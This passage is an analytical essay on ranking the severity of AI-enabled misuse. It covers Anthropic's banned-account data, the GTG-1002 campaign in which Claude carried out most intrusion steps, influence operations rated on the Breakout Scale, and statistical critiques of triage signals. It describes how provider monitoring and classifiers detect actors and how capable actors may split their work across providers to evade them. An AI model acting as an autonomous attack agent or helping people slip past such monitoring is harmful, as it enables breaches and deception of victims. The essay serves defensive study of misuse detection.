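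Even at two requests a second, GTG-1002 would have needed only about seven minutes to make 850 requests, the daily average per account at the peak of Alibaba's distillation campaign. But its total of thousands of requests was very small compared with Alibaba's nearly 3 million a day, so a queue sorted by total volume would have placed it far down. Sorting by rate would have moved it up, along with every legitimate customer whose software calls the model several times a second.

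A high rate is thus mainly a sign of automation, and whether it is alarming depends on what the automated system is doing. Anthropic also found that the group fed Claude far more data than it got back as text. This was another sign of automation, because it suggested that the model was sorting stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader.

The score of 100 doesn't by itself show that automation made GTG-1002 so dangerous. An actor gets 100 only with full marks in all three parts, and this group also had state backing, important targets and confirmed break-ins. A group with the same advantages and no scaffolding might have scored nearly as high.

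Anthropic's description of the tools is better evidence. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software that any security tester can download, and wrote little malware. Most of its custom work went into connecting these tools to Claude and to each other. An analyst who judged attackers by the originality of their malware would have noticed little, even though the group had broken into government agencies and large technology companies.

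### Why scaffolding might be the more lasting marker

Guru and colleagues conclude that the stage of an attack at which an actor uses the model is a helpful marker now but will become less useful. Lateral movement stands out because few actors use a model for it. Work inside a victim's network used to require technical knowledge, but as models supply that knowledge, more low-skilled actors are attempting it. If the trend continues, the techniques that now identify the most dangerous accounts will become normal for the rest too. Anthropic calls scaffolding "the more durable differentiator" because the higher-risk actors build systems in which the model links the stages of an attack with minimal human input.

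The argument is plausible, since a model that helps with single techniques does not automatically give its user a working system for combining them. However, the study reports no measure of scaffolding for the 832 accounts, so the claim rests largely on GTG-1002. More recent cases are needed to show whether scaffolding still distinguishes actors, because a model that can write malware can also write its own scaffolding.

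Anthropic has begun to act on both markers, according to Guru and colleagues. It is extending its classifiers to the techniques associated with high scores, and developing ways to detect long runs of steps without human involvement, decisions by the model about where to go next in a network, and the use of attack tools through MCP.

### What ATT&CK leaves out

All 13,873 observations could be classified in ATT&CK, but the catalogue had no entry for a model that runs an attack. An analyst could record that GTG-1002 scanned a network, stole passwords and copied files, but not that software chose and carried out most of these steps. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that apply across the existing tactics and describe autonomous and decision-making behaviour. They were discussing this with MITRE when they published the study.

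MITRE had already catalogued the campaign when the study came out. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* lists GTG-1002's techniques under version 19 of ATT&CK, released five weeks earlier. Three ATT&CK entries come close to what Guru and colleagues want. Two of them, which MITRE applied to GTG-1002, cover obtaining access to an AI model and generating content. The third, *Query Public AI Services*, covers attackers who use a chatbot to research their targets. None of the three would distinguish a group that asks a model for advice from one that lets it run the operation.

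The count of techniques also depends on who is counting. MITRE's entry lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for the campaign, or 22 if sub-techniques of the same technique count as one. Guru and colleagues, using Anthropic's own records, found 30. MITRE's description of the campaign mentions lateral movement (reaching further machines), but its list omits both of the lateral movement techniques that Guru and colleagues name: logging in remotely over SSH, a standard tool for controlling other computers, and exploiting flaws in remote services. Someone who relied on the public list could therefore miss the strongest marker in the study.

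The catalogue also changes. Version 19 split the defence evasion tactic into two, according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that one covers hiding from security tools and the other covers disrupting them. In Anthropic's data, 65% of the accounts disguised files or code and 55% tampered with defences, so at least a fifth did both. Under version 19, those accounts would count as using one more tactic for the same activity.

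Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. In the October edition of its *Updates*, MITRE (2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. These additions are the closest thing to a response to Anthropic's proposal since the study, though the announcement does not present them as one. MITRE (2026) had also added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, its separate catalogue of threats to AI systems, partly to cover agents that make decisions and act with little human oversight. The ATLAS additions largely concern risks to organisations that use such agents, whereas Guru and colleagues want a way to describe attackers who use them.

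### Verizon's reading of the same data

Anthropic gave a slightly earlier version of the data to Verizon, an American telecommunications company that publishes a yearly analysis of security breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers 793 actors up to February 2026. The median actor used the model for 15 techniques, and in extreme cases an actor used it for 40 or 50. Verizon describes these extreme cases as campaigns over many sessions in which the actor treated the model as a fellow developer throughout the attack.

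Fewer than 1% of the 793 actors, or at most seven, were in the high or critical tier, and these are the accounts a monitoring team most needs to find. The rise in risk that Guru and colleagues found is therefore almost entirely a shift from low to medium. Verizon adds that Anthropic's risk ratings used signals such as the number of detection hits, so a busy account may have scored higher partly because it gave the classifiers more to flag.

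Verizon also tested whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques. For each technique an actor had used, its analysts counted how many pieces of malware or attack tools in MITRE's catalogue also used it. The median was 55. Less than 2.5% of the techniques were rare, meaning that at most one entry in the catalogue used them. Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect. Triage based on the rarity of techniques could therefore pick out only a few accounts, however dangerous the rest were.

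Verizon largely agrees with Anthropic about what makes an actor sophisticated. It puts more weight on how attackers combine the stages and let an agent make decisions about targets than on the individual techniques. It still recommends tracking how many actors get help with a greater variety of techniques, as well as how many have a higher risk profile and which of them do something new. The two positions are compatible because a rise in breadth across all actors would show that AI is helping attackers with more of their work, even if breadth is a poor way to rank individual actors.

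Verizon could also compare the banned accounts' activity with its own records of breaches, and the entry method the accounts used most was not the one that was growing among victims. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, more than any other method, but the share of breaches that began with phishing has barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, although it could be helping with fraud against individuals, which the records do not cover. Exploiting software flaws made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques, but it has become the most common way into the organisations in Verizon's records and now begins 31% of breaches. Verizon does not show that AI caused this increase.

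## The view that severity lies in consequences

Verizon could compare attackers' habits with breaches because it had records of what had happened to the victims. Supporters of the third view would judge every case by such records. They consider an operation severe if it has cost people money, exposed their secrets, misled them or injured them. They treat the number of requests, the techniques and the degree of automation only as clues to those effects.

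Automation is an imperfect sign of severity. Anthropic found that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in its 2026 collection. The techniques were mostly familiar too, so the damage depended a good deal on what the attackers found once inside. The Russian espionage group, for example, used stolen login details to enter a North African government agency and took over its central account server. This gave the group more than 300,000 national identity records, whereas the same steps against a company's empty test server would have hurt nobody.

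Anyone who measures consequences has to decide which ones count. A lone attacker in the collection took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, a small fraction of the terabyte that the extortionists took from a single company. But the attacker combined it with material from earlier leaks and published the result on hidden websites, where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The consequences for the people listed may have been serious even though the amount of data stolen was comparatively small.

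Fraud investigators can add up the losses in each case, but an *influence operation*, a covert attempt to sway public opinion or politics, has no comparable unit of harm. Influence operations are also where analysts have done the most to develop a shared measure of consequences.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can count an influence operation's posts, but they can rarely tell whether anyone changed their mind, and they often don't know what the operators wanted to achieve. Ben Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2020, proposed comparing operations by how far their content travels:

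| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Prominent people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

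Suppose a hundred fake accounts on X praise a government minister and only the other fake accounts respond. The operation is in Category One whether they post a hundred times or a million. If a national newspaper then reports one of the posts as the view of an ordinary voter, the operation moves to Category Four.

Nimmo wanted researchers to be able to rate an operation as soon as they found it, from evidence that others could check. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains that they can do this without measuring whether the people targeted changed their behaviour. The scale therefore mostly measures exposure, which precedes any harm. Category Six is the exception because it includes operations that prompt a policy response, which is a real consequence. But it also includes operations that call for violence, which is a feature of their content,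 so an operation can reach the top of the scale because of what it might cause.

### Output and reach in Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's collection describes nine influence operations and rates eight of them on the scale:

| Operation | What the operators produced or ran | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily content for a radio station, from one Claude account | Four |
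| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans and propaganda, from three Claude accounts | Three |
| Operation directed by the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
| Supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, from 29 Claude accounts | Three |
| French advertising agency | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and over 250 commenting accounts | Two |
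| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Exiled Iranian opposition group | Content for the group's own broadcasters and social media accounts | Two |
| Kenyan political campaign | Tweets in batches of exactly 50 | One |

The largest collection of articles and the largest network of fake accounts are both in Category Two, while a single account used to write for a radio station reached Category Four. Access to an audience explains the difference better than output does. The Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, wrote for Radio Lengo Songo. The Russian mercenary organisation Wagner founded the station in 2017, according to the research project All Eyes on Wagner. The station already had a frequency and a staff. The operators also got their material onto the national broadcaster by offering places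 on a Russian training programme for journalists in return for airtime.

The French agency had no existing audience and had to build one. It registered its websites within ten weeks in mid-2025, gave each a matching X account, and used the commenting accounts to promote them. It published in about 20 languages for readers on six continents, and sometimes had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic found little sign that real people responded.

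The Malaysian case shows that actors can fake signs of reach as well as posts. Its operators could set how many artificial views each politician's account would receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister. An analyst who assumed the views were real would have counted the operation's own activity as evidence of its effect.

In the unrated case, four people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media. Anthropic could match only some of it with published items, which ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went on air. The company concludes that content reached the largest number of real people when state media distributed it.

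The ratings are rough. Nimmo's Category Three requires several communities as well as several platforms, but Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi and UAE-directed operations there mainly because of the number of platforms they used. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi stories had reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. The Malaysian operation also used several platforms without reaching real communities, yet Anthropic rated it Category Two. A difference of one category between these cases therefore means little, but the gap between the radio station and the fake news sites is harder to dismiss.

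### Different channels within one operation

The operator in Bangui may have been better at propaganda than the French agency. Comparing content from the same operator removes most of that problem, and OpenAI gave an example in February 2026. A user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six different X accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed, but the operator, the model and the prompt were the same.

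OpenAI rated operations on the Breakout Scale throughout 2026:

| Report | Operation and main use of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|
| February | "Trolling Stone": articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Four, low end |
| February | "No Bell": articles on African politics under a fake expert's name | Four, low end |
| February | "Fish Food": posts for the Rybar network and apparently unrelated accounts | Three, top end |
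| June | "Data Center Bandwagon": posts blaming AI for American electricity prices | Two |
| June | "Tech and Tariffs": large batches of comments criticising the United States | One |
| August | Posts promoting the sham International Burke Institute | Three, low end |
| October | "Dark Clark": internal reports for a Russian operation in Latin America | Five |
| October | "Bogus Bylines": articles by seven invented journalists | Four |
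| October | "Bogus Bylines": social media comments | Two |

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the June cases. The operators of "Tech and Tariffs" often asked for a specific number of short comments at a time, but most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no response. CyberScoop, a security news site, calls outside engagement an imperfect but important indicator of an operation's impact, and reports that the two June campaigns received little of it.

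"Bogus Bylines" appears twice because OpenAI rated its two activities separately. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes how the Iranian operators polished articles about the war between the United States and Iran, then wrote emails offering them to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared this way. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. An AI company that ranked the accounts by the number of texts requested could easily have given the comments more weight than the articles.

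"Dark Clark" was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category Five. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most instances OpenAI did not see them use its models to write the propaganda. They ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented director called Mia Clark. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what the center published was original research by Latin American employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

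The evidence of impact came from outside ChatGPT. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Bolivian government issued a denial. In Peru, the operators claimed to have sent schools a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist widely hated in Poland. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

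A monitor who saw only the status reports could have taken them for ordinary office work. Their content revealed the operation but exaggerated its success. OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so it did not rely on their claims alone.

### What a reach rating can miss

A higher category does not always mean a larger audience. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, yet "Fish Food" ranks below "No Bell", whose most popular known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. "No Bell" reached Category Four because African news websites had published its articles. An operation can move up the scale when its content spreads from social media into the news, even if few people read the article. Some of the outlets in the Iranian case were also not very selective. One was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where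 users can post without prior review by staff.

After exposing 30 operations in two and a half years, OpenAI reported that operations that place content in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. If "further" means a higher category, this is partly true by definition, because Category Four requires coverage in mainstream media. The view counts of the six tweets are better evidence that distribution matters, because they do not depend on the scale.

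A more serious problem is that some operations do not need a large audience. The exiled Iranian group received only a Two, but its members had an AI agent learn a real activist's writing style from about 8,400 Telegram posts and then chat with the activist's contacts while posing as that person. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know. The group also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran and sorted a larger set of targets by details such as age, political views and arrest history. A leak of those files could endanger people who had never seen any of the group's propaganda.

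*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but works poorly for others. The framework it proposes also covers individual conversations between people and AI, and efforts to become part of a community. In 2025, Anthropic had called for new measures of relationship building.

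In the UAE-directed operation, the operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the United Nations Human Rights Council while posing as independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. A few diplomats could matter more here than all the followers of the 300 fake influencers. Anthropic's summary of trends describes testimony delivered at a live session, but in its account of the case, the company says it could not confirm whether any reached its intended audience. Anthropic kept the rating at Three because it could not confirm broad public attention or an effect on policy.

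### Outcome scales for cyber attacks and crime

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre also sorts incidents into six categories, but Category 1 is the worst. A Category 1 attack disrupts essential services for a sustained period or affects national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Category 6 includes attacks on individuals. The category depends on who is affected and how badly, and the number of techniques or attempts the attacker used is not part of the definitions.

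The British scheme also covers harm that has not happened yet. It places a serious impact on a large organisation in Category 3, a considerable risk to one in Category 4, and early signs of activity against one in Category 5. In effect, responders lower the severity rating by one category for each degree of uncertainty instead of waiting until the damage is complete.

Criminologists have a finer measure. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, devised by Lawrence Sherman and colleagues, gives each offence a weight equal to the number of days in prison at which English sentencing guidelines start for a first offender. Murder counts for 5,475 days, or 15 years. An offence with a weight of ten days would have to occur 548 times to add up to more than one murder. In symbols, if an offender has committed nᵢ offences of type i, and each has weight wᵢ, the total harm is

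H = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Counting offences is a special case of the index in which every offence has the same weight. The index still depends on volume, but a few heavily weighted offences can outscore many lightly weighted ones. It measures consequences only on average, because two burglaries of the same legal type get the same weight even if one victim lost a television and the other lost their life savings.

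The index lets researchers check whether the people who offend most often also do the most harm. Matthew Bland and Barak Ariel applied it to about 36,000 reports of domestic abuse in the English county of Suffolk. Fewer than 2% of the pairs of victim and abuser accounted for 80% of the harm, and more than half of those pairs had no earlier police contact about domestic abuse. Officers who ranked pairs by previous calls would have missed most of the worst cases. The study shows that a short record can precede very serious harm. It doesn't contradict the finding that chronic offenders commit most violence, since it covers one kind of crime and only what victims reported.

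AI companies have no equivalent of the sentencing guidelines. The Breakout Scale can rank a fake radio report above a batch of tweets, but it can't be used to compare either with a romance scam or a stolen patient database. To rank all of these in one queue, someone would have to choose common weights.

### When the consequences come too late

The simplest objection to judging severity by consequences is that a monitor has to act before they occur. A rating based on harm done would have been zero for the Tumbler Ridge account until the day of the shooting. Anthropic often sees influence operations while the actors are still planning the campaign and writing the material, before it has any reach to measure.

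Judging severity by consequences also makes an operation look milder the sooner a provider stops it. Suppose two operations each gain 1,000 new readers a week. If the provider bans one after two weeks and the other after 50, they will have reached 2,000 and 50,000 readers. The second will look 25 times as severe, although the only difference is the date of the ban. If a provider is quickest to ban the actors it considers most dangerous, those actors may even look the least severe.

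Anthropic attributes the low rating of the 70 fake news sites, Category Two, to early disruption, saying it acted before they could build a real audience. This probably explains only part of the rating, which may reflect weak distribution just as much. The sites were already publishing coordinated articles on 11 September 2025, and the collection covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards. The network therefore had at least two and a half months to find readers, and it published thousands of articles.

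Even late ratings can be wrong. In October 2024, OpenAI placed a campaign called "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites. OpenAI (2025) later reported that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and other researchers had shown that the partnerships were probably fictional. The AI companies are also rating operations that used their own products, and Nimmo is now a principal investigator at OpenAI. His experience should help OpenAI apply the scale consistently, but it was outside researchers who corrected the "Stop News" rating.

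### Estimating consequences in advance

Defenders of the third view can answer that a monitor can rank cases by harm before it happens, by estimating what each operation would do if nobody stopped it. The British incident categories and the impact part of Anthropic's ARiES score already include risk as well as damage. Ranking by expected harm would extend this to the whole queue.

The Burke Institute's social media posts generally had few views, but OpenAI considered its infrastructure more significant than its audience. The operators had built a credible-looking institution with supposed experts, a library of copied research and an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty". They could have put all of this to wider use later, so anyone who judged the operation only by its results so far would have underestimated it.

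Estimates of this kind can also be far too high. OpenAI found little evidence that the covert campaign against Japan's prime minister reached many people, although a large effect had seemed likely because the campaign belonged to a well-staffed Chinese effort with more than 100 listed tactics. No video that OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views, and the campaign's most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign, but what it found suggests that an operation's resources poorly predict its reach.

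Distribution looks more promising as a basis, and an AI company can sometimes see it before anything is published. In the Central African case, the operator had Claude write employment contracts for the radio station and recommend which of its staff to dismiss. In "Bogus Bylines", the operators asked ChatGPT for emails to editors. A company can learn more about the likely audience from a few requests like these than from thousands of comments for accounts that nobody follows. To find out how well such requests predict harm, it would have to record its forecast before the content appears and compare it with the result. The published cases give only ratings made afterwards.

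The people who see an operation's effects can also help providers find it sooner. Anthropic found the Central African account after a tip from the researchers behind All Eyes on Wagner, and the Kenyan account after a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell" after a lead from Meta, which could see the fake news pages on Facebook that the ChatGPT user was writing for.

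## What the banned-account data can and cannot show

Case studies can show that a quiet account may do great harm, but not how often this happens. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed are better evidence on that point. They found a correlation of 0.27 between the number of ATT&CK techniques an account used and its ARiES score, and concluded that breadth is a weak predictor of risk. That conclusion depends on how accounts entered the sample and what the score measures.

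### The correlation at face value

Breadth accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. The implication for triage is clearer if we count how many of the riskiest accounts a reviewer would find by starting with the broadest ones.

If breadth and risk follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, the broadest tenth of accounts would contain about 20% of the riskiest tenth, compared with 10% for a tenth picked at random. A reviewer who read the 83 broadest of 832 accounts would find about 17 of the 83 riskiest and miss 66, while a reviewer who read 83 at random would find about eight.

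The broadest 1% of the 832 accounts would contain about 5% of the riskiest 1%, which is five times better than chance. But 1% is only eight accounts, so someone who read the eight broadest would most likely find none of the eight riskiest. Reading the 83 broadest would turn up about two of them.

Breadth is a weak guide, but a team with no other information would still benefit from using it. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, since the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.21 to 0.33 if the accounts were a random sample. The normal distribution is only an approximation because technique counts have a long upper tail. That tail includes several low-risk actors, so breadth may be a worse guide at the highest counts than these figures suggest.

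### Range restriction

The sample leaves out users whom reviewers cleared and banned users whose records were too thin to map. Such omissions can hide a real relationship. Universities have this problem when they check whether an entrance exam predicts students' results, because they have results only for the applicants they admitted. Those applicants all did fairly well in the exam, so their marks vary too little to predict much. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam's value for choosing students by how well it ranks the students already chosen. Many studies still contain this mistake, which leads some researchers to conclude that a useful test is nearly worthless.

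The standard correction for range restriction is

R = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

where r is the correlation in the sample and u is the standard deviation of breadth among all flagged accounts divided by its standard deviation in the sample. If breadth varies twice as much among all flagged accounts, u is 2 and the correlation rises from 0.27 to 0.49.

The doubling is a guess, and the true ratio could be below 1. If most flagged accounts are false alarms that show one technique or none, breadth may vary less in the whole queue than among the banned accounts. With half the spread, the same formula lowers the correlation to 0.14.

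The formula also assumes that the selection used breadth itself. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives an example of such direct selection: Austrian medical schools, which choose students by an entrance exam alone. Selection is indirect when it uses some other variable that is related to the predictor, the outcome or both. Anthropic's selection was indirect, because a ban depends on what the user did, and the detail in the record depends partly on how much the user did.

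Looking only at banned accounts could easily make the relationship between breadth of misuse and severity look weaker than it is. An account that engaged in only one kind of misuse may get banned only if that misuse was serious, while an account that engaged in twenty kinds may get banned even if each was minor. The narrow accounts in the sample would then be worse than narrow accounts in general.

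How much this matters depends on what a monitoring team wants breadth to do. Suppose that half the accounts in a queue are harmless, and that the two halves look like this:

| | Mean techniques (standard deviation) | Mean risk score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful accounts | 16 (8) | 47 (12) |
| Harmless accounts | 2 (2) | 10 (5) |

If breadth also had no relation to risk within either half, the correlation across the whole queue would still be about 0.69, because harmful accounts are higher on both measures. Breadth would then separate harmful accounts from harmless ones very well, but it wouldn't help in deciding which harmful account was worst. If the correlation among the harmful accounts were 0.27, the correlation across the whole queue would be about 0.76.

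Range restriction is therefore a strong objection to using the study as evidence that breadth has no place in triage. Uetz and colleagues' experiments with security alerts already suggest that variety is good at picking out real attacks. Range restriction is a much weaker objection to the claim that breadth ranks harmful actors poorly, since the study compared harmful actors with one another. That claim is still somewhat uncertain, because the banned accounts with thin records might have shown a stronger relationship.

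### Measurement error

Both measures contain errors. Each step from an account's record to its list of techniques could miss a technique or add one that the actor never used. Claude graded part of the risk score. The researchers use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so if someone spread one attack over four accounts, the data could show four actors, each with a narrow range of techniques.

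Random errors like these make a correlation look weaker than it is. The usual correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

r(true) = r / √(reliability of breadth × reliability of score)

A measure's *reliability* is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between accounts. If both reliabilities are 0.7, which is again an assumption, the correlation rises to 0.39.

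That figure describes the relation between true breadth and true risk, but reviewers cannot observe true breadth. To find the accounts that are really dangerous, they have to sort the queue by the count they have, including its errors. For their purposes, only the errors in the score need correcting, which gives 0.32.

The next table shows what each assumption would mean for triage, again with normal distributions:

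| Assumption | Correlation | Share of the riskiest tenth found in the broadest tenth | How often the broader of two accounts is riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth varies half as much in the whole queue | 0.14 | 15% | 54% |
| No correction | 0.27 | 20% | 59% |
| Errors in the score corrected | 0.32 | 23% | 60% |
| Errors in both measures corrected | 0.39 | 26% | 63% |
| Breadth varies twice as much in the whole queue | 0.49 | 32% | 66% |
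| Twice the variation, and errors in the score corrected | 0.56 | 36% | 69% |

Measurement error leaves the main claim standing. Even the most generous combination puts nearly two thirds of the riskiest accounts outside the broadest tenth.

### Circularity

The correction for measurement error assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is doubtful here because both measures come from the same activity. A longer account record gives researchers more techniques to extract. It also gives them more evidence of the user's intentions and more detection hits, which Verizon lists among the signals behind the ratings. Longer records could therefore produce a positive correlation even if breadth were unrelated to danger.

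This kind of circularity makes the correlation too high, whereas range restriction and random error probably make it too low. The circularity objection to the study therefore strengthens the claim that breadth is a weak predictor, because the true correlation could be below 0.27.

Circularity is a bigger problem for the claim that the stage of an attack indicates severity much better than activity volume does. Accounts that used the model for lateral movement scored 10.5 points higher on average than accounts that did not, but some of that gap exists because the scoring gives lateral movement extra weight.

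The gap is also hard to compare with a correlation of 0.27 until both are on the same scale. For a feature that an account either has or lacks, the correlation with the score is

r = d · √(p(1 − p)) / s

where d is the difference in average score, p is the share of accounts with the feature and s is the standard deviation of the scores. Here d is 10.5 and p is 54/832, or about 6.5%. If s were 12, the correlation would be 0.22, which is lower than the figure for breadth. Lateral movement can't account for much of the variation among 832 accounts when only 54 of them used it.

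A fairer test for triage assumes that a reviewer has time to read 54 accounts. With the same standard deviation and roughly normal scores, the 54 lateral movement accounts would include about 17 of the 83 riskiest, compared with about 12 for the 54 broadest accounts. The lateral movement figure would be between 14 and 20 for any standard deviation from 10 to 15. Lateral movement is still the better signal in this test, but its advantage is modest, and part of it comes from how the accounts were scored.

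### Concern, uplift and harm

No statistical correction can turn ARiES into a measure of harm, because only 30 of its 100 points concern consequences, and an actor can receive those points for potential harm.

Guru and colleagues describe breadth, skill and interface as weak predictors of *uplift*, meaning how much more an actor can do with the model's help than without it. A skilled person can be very dangerous with little uplift. For example, an experienced attacker might break into a hospital by hand and use Claude only to tidy up a few scripts. Up to 35 points of the score depend on how far the model could enable the harm and on the interface, so a novice who got a working exploit from the model could score higher than this attacker.

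This is the most serious objection to using the result as evidence about harm. The correlation between breadth and actual damage could be higher or lower than 0.27, and the study gives no way to tell which. The objection matters less to a company that wants to know where its model makes attacks easier, since ARiES comes closer to measuring that.

### Rare techniques and the rise in scores

The findings about particular techniques are based on small numbers of accounts. Guru and colleagues list remote services, such as logging in to other machines over SSH, among the techniques that were three to five times more common in the highest-risk group, but fewer than 12 accounts used the model for remote services. If 11 did, and the highest-risk group was the top 83 accounts, chance alone would put about one of the 11 in that group. Three to five times as many would be only three to five accounts,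 and moving one account in or out of the group would change the ratio by almost one.

The researchers also compared 482 techniques. With so many, a few rare ones will look much more common among high-risk actors by chance, and these stand out in a list of the largest differences. A new set of accounts would probably show smaller ratios for the same techniques.

The gap for lateral movement in general is 10.5 points. With 54 accounts and a standard deviation of 12, the margin of error is a little over three points either way, so the small sample does not explain the gap. Sample size also has little effect on the overall correlation, which draws on all 832 accounts. But hardly any actors reached the high or critical tier, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between low-risk and medium-risk actors and is weak evidence about the few cases that matter most.

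Better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts at medium risk or above. If Anthropic became better at noticing work inside victims' networks, later accounts would score higher even if attackers had not changed. This weakens the claim that AI made attackers more dangerous during the year, but it hardly affects the result for breadth. A rise in scores unrelated to breadth adds variation that breadth can't explain, which slightly lowers the correlation between breadth and risk score. The reported rise would correspond to a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations in every account's score. Without that shift, the correlation would be about 0.28 instead of 0.27.

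### What one company's records leave out

*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that more sophisticated actors may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. It concludes that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

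The same behaviour would distort the measure of breadth. An actor might write phishing emails with one company's model, develop malware with a model on a private machine and ask Claude only how to search a stolen database. Anthropic would record a narrow range of activity, although the operation was broad. If capable actors divide their work this way more often than others do, the breadth one company sees will be a less reliable sign of danger than the actor's full breadth.

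This changes little for Anthropic's own triage, because its reviewers can rank accounts only by what they see. But it is a good reason not to apply the result to attackers in general, or to a company with different users. An investigator who could combine several providers' records might find that breadth predicts risk better than 0.27 indicates.

The study also leaves the question of volume open, because it counted kinds of activity and not requests. The two probably go together to some extent, but a result for one says very little about the other. If requests and techniques had a correlation of a, and techniques and risk a correlation of b, the correlation between requests and risk could lie anywhere in the range

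ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a at 0.6 and b at 0.27, the range is −0.61 to 0.93. The study would have produced the same result for breadth whether the busiest accounts were the safest or the most dangerous.

### Data that would settle the question

A better study would start with a random sample of all flagged accounts, including those that reviewers cleared and those with sparse records. The researchers would record each account's number of requests, number of techniques and rate of activity, and link accounts that belong to the same actor. They could then compare the correlations in the whole sample with those in the harmful accounts alone, to measure how much studying only harmful accounts distorts the result.

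The people who rate severity should not see the number of requests, the list of techniques or the classifier flags. Two raters could each read a short description of what the actor was trying to do, to whom, and how far the attempt had got. If the descriptions were all about the same length, raters couldn't mistake a long record for a serious case. The agreement between the two raters would also provide an estimate of the ratings' reliability to replace the assumed value of 0.7.

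Later outcomes are harder to obtain, but Anthropic already has some. Its September 2026 collection reports that the Russian espionage group took mail from at least eight organisations, and that one extortionist used a break-in at a software company to reach the data of about 200 of its customers. In the case of an energy company, the extortionists said they could control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes. A study would have to separate such claims from confirmed damage. The collection alone can't provide the missing correlation, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and describes them as not typical of misuse.

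The sample would also have to be large enough to include many of the worst cases. For a correlation of 0.27, the normal distribution implies that about 28% of the riskiest 1% of accounts fall in the broadest tenth. If so, researchers would need about 80 accounts from the riskiest 1% to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. To get that many from a random sample, they would need roughly 8,000 harmful accounts, nearly ten times as many as Guru and colleagues had.

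## Evidence from fraud detection

Fraud investigators have much of the outcome data that AI companies lack, because many victims report how much they lost. Investigators can use these reports to check whether the most common types of fraud also cause the largest losses. Banks have also long used the number of recent payments on a card to judge whether a thief has it.

### Cases and losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists just over a million complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Phishing and spoofing made up 19% of the complaints but only 1% of the losses, while investment fraud made up 7% of the complaints and 41% of the losses.

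British banks and other financial firms report their cases to a trade body, which publishes them in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The table shows some of the commonest and costliest types in each country:

| Type of fraud | Cases in 2025 | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
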